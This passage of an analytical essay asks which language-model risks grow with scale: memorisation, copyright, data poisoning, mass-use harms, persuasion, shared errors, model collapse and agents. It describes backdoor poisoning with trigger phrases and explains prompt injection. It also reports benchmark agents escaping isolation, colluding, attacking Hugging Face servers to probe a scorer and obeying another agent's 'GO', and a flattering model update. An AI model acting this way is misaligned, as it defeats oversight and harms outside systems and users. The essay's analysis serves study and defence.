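An old encyclopaedia has the same fault, so the size of the dataset doesn't create this risk. The risk could pass the dependence test if so many people wrote with one model's help that its usual wording slowed change in everyone's language. This effect would depend on the number of users, and the 2021 argument includes no measurement of it.

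### Documentation debt

Anyone who wants to correct these problems first has to know what is in the data. Bender and colleagues warn of documentation debt, which builds up when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

If the proposal means that people should read the data, it would rule out almost every modern dataset. A person who checked one page a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 3,000 years to get through C4. But Dodge and colleagues documented a good deal of C4 after it was built by using programs and samples. They recommend describing where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. It is easy to forget the removed text, which is where they found the difference between dialects.

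Their audit also found test questions in the training data. For the summarisation and text-generation benchmarks they checked, between 2 and 25 per cent of the correct outputs appeared word for word in C4. A model could therefore score well by recalling answers. Without access to the data, outsiders can't tell how much this affects a published score.

Most companies do not give outsiders access to their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Five of these concerned the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party had access, and whether outsiders could recreate it. The average score on those five was 15 per cent, lower than for any other topic. Eight companies disclosed none of them. The other five, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta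 and Writer, disclosed the size of their data. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests.

The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also did worse. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. If so, the size of these datasets isn't the main obstacle to disclosure, since a company that knows its data well may still have good reason not to describe it publicly.

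IBM disclosed all five properties and scored 95 overall, which also suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost 10 million dollars, including 4 million for processing data. Although the model is small, this shows that a commercial developer can spend a large part of its budget on data.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most text, but need not list individual works. Such a summary could show that a dataset relies heavily on American websites, but it would probably not have shown that a word list removed 42 per cent of the documents in one dialect.

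Open datasets allow much closer inspection. Anyone can download C4, or the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, and look for problems that its creators missed. This changes the 2021 argument somewhat, because although a large dataset is hard to document after it is built, outsiders can do so gradually if its owner publishes it. For a closed dataset, the risk clearly passes the control test, because checks that a small team could once do by reading now need programs, computing power and permission.

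### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. This is called memorisation, and it matters for privacy when the text contains someone's phone number and for copyright when it comes from a novel. Memorisation is older than neural networks. The four-gram model trained on Shakespeare copied him because it had too little text to learn from, whereas transformers memorise even when trained on huge amounts of text.

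Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how much of their training data language models memorise. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They counted a 50-token passage (about 25 words) as memorised if the model reproduced it exactly when given the text before it. This standard is strict, since a single wrong token disqualifies the passage.

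Three things raised the share of memorised passages:

- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters memorised 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of passages after 50 tokens of the original text and 65 per cent after 450.

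The percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile as a whole. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

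All the GPT-Neo models had the same training data, so the first result shows that memorisation grows with model size, but not whether it grows with dataset size. More text could even lower the share that a model of a given size memorises. But larger web collections contain more copies of the same pages, and repetition strongly increased memorisation. Removing duplicates helps, though Carlini and colleagues still found some memorisation of passages with only a few copies. *TildeOpen LLM* reports low average memorisation. The text that the model copied from English and French pages was boilerplate, such as page headers, from a part of the data that the developers had not fully checked for duplicates.

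*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B, a recent model, completed only 1.6 per cent of sampled Python functions almost exactly as they appear in its training data. A comparison model with less exposure to those functions did the same for 1.2 per cent, presumably because many functions are easy to guess. By the paper's stricter count, exposure in training explained the match for about 0.5 per cent of functions. Even that small share of a very large collection is a lot of code.

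A language model's average rate of memorisation across books can be low even when it has memorised a few of them completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it could reproduce almost word for word.

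For passages this long, researchers usually accept small differences from the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) requires a match to be close and long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. This rules out stock phrases that a model could produce by chance, but it also misses some short passages that the model did memorise.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) suggests that post-training can hide memorised text without removing it. In its study of 81 books, further training could raise the share of a book's text that models reproduced to between 2.5 and more than 15 times that of an ordinary chatbot. These multiples don't show how much text the models reproduced, which could still be a small share of each book.

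Memorisation as such passes neither the threshold test nor the mechanism test, because small models also do it and it gets worse gradually. Reproducing an entire novel comes closer to a threshold, as most of the models tested couldn't do it. The control test gives a clearer result, because memorisation is hard to check for. Carlini and colleagues calculated that checking every passage in the Pile would take a single graphics processor more than 30 years, so they tested samples of about 50,000 passages. Checking is harder still because a short prompt can fail to reveal text that a longer one would.

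### Copyright in US courts

More than 100 pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, 2026). The main US rulings so far concern fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copy, the kind of work copied, how much of it was used and whether the copy harms the original's market. The dates and outcomes below come from The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

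| Case | Ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 23 June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but the judge refused to excuse copies downloaded from pirate sites |
| Kadrey v. Meta | 25 June 2025 | Meta won on training, because 13 authors lacked evidence of harm to their market |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | 29 September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries was not fair use |

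Anthropic settled the claims about pirated books for 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars per work before costs, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) concludes that a company can win the argument about training and still owe a great deal for how it got the books. The settlement does not cover text that Anthropic's models produce.

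The two California judges reached the same result for different reasons. The judge in the Meta case wrote that such copying will often be illegal. As The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains, he warned that a flood of competing AI text could defeat a fair-use defence if authors brought better evidence. ROSS is the only one of the three cases decided by an appeals court, but it concerned a tool that returned passages from existing court opinions. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI in a footnote. The ruling could still help authors in chatbot cases because the court took into account harm to the market for licensing text as training data.

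None of these rulings decides whether a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy of it. If it is, merely distributing the model could infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely hold that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract, though they find this result unsatisfying. (Lemley previously represented the defendants in both California cases.) One difficulty with this approach is that further training can make some books easier to reproduce, so whether a model counts as a copy might depend on what somebody later does to it.

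### Poisoned documents

Training on web text also lets strangers deliberately influence a model. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes documents designed to teach an unwanted behaviour to any model trained on them. This behaviour can be a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, larger datasets would be harder to attack because the attacker would have to supply more documents. At the average document length in the experiment below, 0.1 per cent is about 155,000 documents for a dataset of 260 billion tokens and more than 5 million for one of 9 trillion.

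In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models had proportionally more training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 50 when the trigger was present.

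The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Adding 20 times as much clean text made almost no difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another, simpler reason may be that clean documents contain no evidence about what should follow a trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text. Similarly, a billion new sentences would not change a word's row in the bigram table built from "I am Sam" if none of them contained that word. This explanation isn't specific to large models, and it is incomplete, because further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in one of the experiments.

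That experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on the open model Pythia, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true in post-training, when Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success depended little on whether they mixed in 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

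When an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, many more people could carry it out, because they would have to publish only a few hundred documents, not millions. Adding more clean text doesn't prevent the attack, and checking a sample is unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If 250 of C4's 365 million documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would include one of them less than 1 per cent of the time. Filters that look for suspicious text could do much better, especially if the poisoned text is obvious gibberish.

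Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset has more places to insert documents while the number needed stays the same. The claim that this number stays the same is well supported for models up to 13 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it holds for the largest commercial models, or for behaviours more complicated than gibberish and switching languages. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, as it would have to for an attacker to affect a finished chatbot. Earlier studies of this were inconclusive.

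## Risks that grow with the number of users

A company can multiply a model's reach without changing the model. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). OpenAI's announced figure for November 2023 was 100 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

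Suppose something goes wrong for 0.1 per cent of users each week. That would have been 100,000 people in 2023 and would be 1.2 million now. Each of them suffers the same harm as before, so the total risk is twelve times as large.

The total over a year depends on who these people are. If the failure is random, a regular user's chance of meeting it at least once in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{52} \approx 5.1\%,$$

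which comes to about 61 million people. If it depends on something stable, such as the dialect a person writes in, the total stays at 1.2 million, but the same people meet the failure every week.

Very rare failures are also hard to find by testing before release. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs about 3/*r* conversations, where *r* is the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would therefore require about 30 million tests, yet it would still reach about 120 people a week if every user had only one conversation a week. A harm that grows only in proportion to the number of users can therefore pass the control test, which is met when a remedy that worked at small size stops working, because testing before release no longer finds the harm.

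Google and Meta also have assistants of roughly ChatGPT's size. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that each company reports about a billion monthly users, but warns that monthly and weekly figures aren't comparable. The figures also can't simply be added up, because many people use more than one assistant.

### People in crisis

Mental health is the best-documented example of how a small percentage of users can be a large number of people. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column converts them to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI (2025) reported in the same month.

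| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users (%) | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The numbers are also uncertain because the conditions are so rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warns that the estimates may change materially. Suppose, for example, that 5 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches four of them but also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, which is three people. It would flag 7 in 10,000, matching the published figure, but three of those seven would be false alarms.

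Even accurate figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused these crises. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are in trouble. The estimates have no comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots. People can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but those counted in the attachment figure may already have been lonely. Chatbots may still cause harm. To find out, researchers would have to give some people access at random, or follow the same people over time.

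The model's responses are easier to measure. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, of 39 to 52 per cent. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the measurements itself. Clinicians agreed with one another about which responses were acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

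The update reached everyone who used that model, which is an advantage of having so many people on one system, but a bad update reaches them just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. A bad therapist harms only their own patients, whereas a flattering update can push people all over the world in the same direction in the same week. This partly meets the dependence test. Each person could be harmed alone, but the simultaneous effect exists only because so many people use one model.

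### Energy

The energy needed to train a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. The highest training emissions that Bender and colleagues cite are 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 60 times what an average person causes in a year. Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated this figure for a translation model built with neural architecture search, which automatically tries out many network designs.

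That estimate now looks far too high. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, revised it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) to about 3.2 tonnes, or 88 times less. They explained that the search had tested its designs on a small stand-in model, while Strubell's estimate assumed a full-sized one. Google's hardware and data centres also used less energy than the estimate assumed. The correction relies on Google's own records, and Google has an interest in a low figure, but the explanation is specific and seems plausible.

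Bender and colleagues also expected that running a model could cost far more than training it in the long run. Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. He didn't explain how OpenAI had measured this. Google published a more detailed estimate in August 2025, with a median of 0.24 watt-hours for a text prompt to Gemini. If 1.2 billion people each sent 20 prompts a week at 0.34 watt-hours, the yearly total would be

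$$1.2 \times 10^9 \times 20 \times 52 \times 0.34 \text{ Wh} \approx 0.42 \text{ TWh}.$$

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The 0.42 terawatt-hours is about a thousandth of that. Data centres also store files, stream video and run websites, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use, though people often attribute all of it to AI.

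The small fraction does not mean that AI's energy use is negligible, because the calculation leaves out training, images and video and assumes short text exchanges. A model that reasons at length or works on a program for an hour can write thousands of times as many tokens as a short answer. The agency expects data-centre consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

Energy use passes none of the four tests. Bender and colleagues also ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi. More users can make that unfairness worse, but most industrial pollution has been unfair in the same way.

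### Trust in fluent text

People who read a sentence in their own language normally assume that somebody meant it. They form a rough picture of the writer, fill in what the writer left unsaid, and expect the writer to be accountable for the sentence. Bender and colleagues argue that readers do the same with a language model's text, even though there may be no person or organisation accountable for it. Their paper includes a passage in which GPT-3 describes the career of a Russian mercenary leader, with dates and postings. The passage reads like an entry in a reference work, and its style doesn't help a reader tell a correct date from an invented one.

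In 2017, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated this as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. According to news reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

The case is good evidence that misplaced trust does harm, but it also shows that the risk is older than large language models. A two-word mistake by an ordinary translation system was enough to cause harm because the police treated the program's words as the man's own. The risk therefore fails the threshold and mechanism tests. It more plausibly passes the control test, because readers could once tell from clumsy wording that a machine had translated a text and might have got it wrong. Bender and colleagues cite research in which a translation's fluency affected how accurate people thought it was,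 and they expect models that stay coherent over long passages to remove the remaining clues.

Later work supports the idea that people judge reliability by the wrong signs. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's actual confidence partly corrected people's estimates.

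The lack of accountability is also easier to fix than Bender and colleagues imply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A company can therefore be held responsible for a model's statements, just as it can for a leaflet. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when the text has passed through several hands or the publisher is anonymous.

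Bender and colleagues worried that people would deliberately misuse language models to produce anonymous text. They describe a 2020 study by McGuffie and Newhouse in which GPT-3 wrote convincingly in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, always on the first or second attempt. An extremist group could use a model to fill a message board with such posts, a task that once took many writers, so that a newcomer seems to be among many like-minded people.

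### Persuasion

A model's ability to change people's minds is a separate question from whether people trust its text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

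For the human side, the researchers held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 members of the public. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm took part as well. The table shows the shift in points compared with the control group.

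| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching used a tool that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

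The AI systems' lead most likely came from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of *accurate* claims for only 75 per cent, so false claims seem to persuade people too. That would matter a great deal for systems that sometimes hallucinate. But 13 averages are a small sample, and the groups also differed in other ways.

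The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. Claude's effect was clearly larger, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

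All this happened in writing, which suits language models. Canvassers normally work by voice or face to face, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. The participants were also in a study, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted political message.

The effects also faded. At a follow-up a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A chatbot that talks to people the week before a vote could therefore matter more than one that tries to change their convictions permanently.

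Persuasion passes the threshold test if the harm is out-arguing experts, since earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. It arguably also passes the mechanism test, because a campaign could always send millions of voters a leaflet full of facts, or send a canvasser to answer one voter's objections, but it couldn't give millions of voters both the facts and individual answers.

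A larger number of users increases the risk mainly by removing a limit on labour. The canvassers in the study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and an AI system can hold that many at the same time. At the £140 an hour the researchers paid, 10,000 ten-minute conversations would cost more than £230,000. Rival campaigns can use the same systems, which may cancel out some of the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues expect access to the best ones to favour organisations that are already rich and powerful. If most voters discuss politics with one company's assistant, its slant could also shift them all in the same direction, and no rival campaign would have an equal chance to reply. This last risk passes the dependence test, though the experiments didn't measure it.

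### Shared errors

Dependence on one model can do harm even when the model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 0.1. The average applicant gets one wrongful rejection in both cases. But with independent employers almost everybody gets several offers, while with a shared model one qualified applicant in ten gets none.

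The result is very sensitive to how many employers share the model. In this table, the rest make independent mistakes.

| Employers sharing a model | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant | Expected number among a million applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

In the last row, halving the model's error rate to 5 per cent would still leave 50,000 people with no offer. A shared model has to be extremely accurate to shut out as few people as a handful of mediocre but independent judges would.

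In practice, the contrast between human recruiters and a shared model is less extreme. Human recruiters also make correlated mistakes, for instance when they all distrust a gap in someone's career. Employers who use the same model give it different instructions and job descriptions, so its assessments will vary.

Having employers buy from different companies may help less than the table suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated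 errors even when they shared neither.

Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key, since two very good models may agree on a correct answer that the test marks as wrong. Good models also fail mostly on hard questions, many of which have one especially plausible wrong option. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when they tested models on screening job applications, and they showed how this could affect who gets hired.

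Shared errors are the clearest case of a risk that passes the dependence test, because a simple scoring formula from the 1970s could have had the same effect if every employer had used it. They also pass the control test, because a person who is unfairly rejected would normally apply somewhere else, and that doesn't help if every employer makes the same error.

### The same answers for everyone

Similar answers can be a loss even when none of them is wrong. Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using about 26,000 real chatbot requests that each have many good answers. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver.

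The researchers found repetition within each model and strong similarity between models from different companies, even though the sampling settings should have allowed variety. People therefore can't expect to avoid the problem just by asking again or switching to a competitor. Likely causes include similar training text and post-training, which can make common answers crowd out rare ones, as it does with solutions to mathematics problems.

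Using language models may also make people's own writing more alike. Doshi and Hauser tested this on a small scale in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better and more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

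Every writer gains from a model's help and has no reason to refuse it. A person who needs one metaphor for a birthday card loses nothing if a thousand strangers use the same one. The loss falls on readers, who see the same metaphor on many cards. This happens only because so many people ask similar models, so the risk depends on the number of users. It is hard to judge how serious the risk is from one experiment with short stories. People have always copied each other's phrases, and textbooks and television also made language more uniform.

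### Model-written text in later training data

Model-generated text that users publish can end up in the training data of later models. Bender and colleagues warned of this in 2021, mainly because of bias. A model picks up a stereotype, people post text that repeats it, and later models learn from those posts. Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 found evidence that machine-generated text was already getting into training data, including patents that software had translated into English. There was little risk of n-gram models filling the web with their text, because hardly anyone would have wanted to publish it.

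A feedback loop doesn't automatically make a bias worse. Suppose that people use a certain stereotype in a share *h* of the relevant texts, that a share *s* of new training text comes from models, and that a model uses the stereotype *a* times as often as its training text does. From one generation to the next, the stereotype's share *y* of the training text changes by

$$y_{\text{new}} = s\,a\,y + (1 - s)\,h.$$

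If the model copies its training text faithfully, then *a* = 1 and *y* stays at *h*. With *h* = 5 per cent, *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, *y* rises over the generations and levels off at 10 per cent. If *s* × *a* is 1 or more, *y* keeps rising until the stereotype is in nearly every text. The stereotype's spread therefore depends on whether models exaggerate it, and post-training can reduce the exaggeration. The formula also assumes that people don't start to copy the models.

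Shumailov and colleagues described a different danger, the loss of rare material, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

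Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences, and one of them states an obscure fact. A perfect model gives that sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none of them states the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Models trained only on those sentences then can't recover it. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84 per cent, even if every model is perfect. Real models also introduce errors.

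The collapse depends on throwing the human text away. In the same study, keeping a tenth of the original data in each generation made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that new text on the web joins the old text and doesn't replace it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved how the test error *E* behaves after *n* generations in each case:

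$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

When the data from every generation are kept, the text of generation *n* is 1/*n* of the total, so its noise adds only 1/*n*² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. The paper's experiments with small language models and image models gave similar results. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. But the error can still rise by about 64 per cent, and this limit was derived for linear regression, not for commercial chatbots.

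Estimates of how much new text machines write vary with the definition. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles on the web, and that the share had stopped growing in 2024. Ahrefs, another marketing company, also reported in 2025 that 74 per cent of newly published pages contained some AI text, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely machine-written. Both companies relied on detection software, which makes mistakes and can hardly tell a person's edited draft from a model's. Their figures also don't measure how much machine-written text enters training data, because developers filter the pages they collect and now deliberately create a good deal of machine-written training text.

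This risk passes the mechanism test, because the loop requires models whose text people want to publish and enough users to publish it. It also passes the control test, because nobody can check the source of every document in a collection of billions of pages, as they could in a small one, and detecting model-written text gets harder as models improve. The safest source of human text is a collection from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Developers can keep such collections indefinitely, but the facts and attitudes in them will become more dated every year.

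## Risks when a model's output is carried out as actions

The software that mistranslated "good morning" did harm only because police officers read its output and believed it. Most of the harms that Bender and colleagues described in 2021 also depend on a reader who believes the output. But when another program runs a model's output as commands, that output can do harm, such as deleting a folder, even if nobody reads or believes it.

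### From text to action

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on their own. An agent uses tools in a loop, so the model predicts each new command from a text that already includes the earlier commands and their results. If *h*ₜ is the text before step *t*, *a*ₜ the command and *o*ₜ the result, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t\, a_t\, o_t,$$

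where writing the three side by side means joining them end to end. Asked for last month's most expensive train ticket, an agent might list the files in a folder, open the one called "expenses", sort it and then write the answer. Nobody has to plan these steps in advance, which is what makes agents useful. It also means that nobody has approved them, unless the program refuses certain commands or asks a person first.

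Developers often run a model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the code can do and whether it can affect anything outside. A sandbox provides some of the protection that a sceptical reader used to provide. But its designers set the limits beforehand, and the model can adapt each new command to the result of the previous one.

### Instructions hidden in data

The user's request and the contents of every page the agent opens enter the model's context, *h*, as one sequence of tokens. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their email, and one message says to forward all invoices to a stranger. Both instructions reach the model in the same form, so it may act on either. This attack is called prompt injection, and in the contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, larger models were worse at resisting it. Models that failed in the contest only produced unwanted text,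 such as a list of the Seven Dwarves, but an agent with access to a mailbox could send the invoices.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Websites used to insert visitors' text directly into these commands, so a visitor could add a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. The centre warns that language models have no such separation, since they only predict the next token from everything before it. Prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed, and the centre advises designers to limit the damage an agent can do.

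Developers mark which words come from the user and train models to ignore commands from elsewhere. This makes attacks succeed less often but does not stop them all. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that about 1 per cent of attacks succeeded in its own tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer current. The company called this a meaningful risk. At a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

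This weakness comes more from putting instructions and data in a single sequence than from the prediction objective. A model trained only for reward would also have it if it received its input this way.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI states that the agents ran code on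 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The benchmark contained many tasks that probably have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents worked out the expected answers within hours, but assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how this scorer worked, not at stealing answers. OpenAI hadn't used such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

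One exchange between agents resembles prompt injection. An agent wrote in its chain of thought that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Receiving instructions and other text in a single sequence may not fully explain this behaviour, because OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks. Other agents read the same board, described the attack as unethical and left.

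METR's account is independent but limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and training was outside the scope of their investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators.

### The Medicare portal

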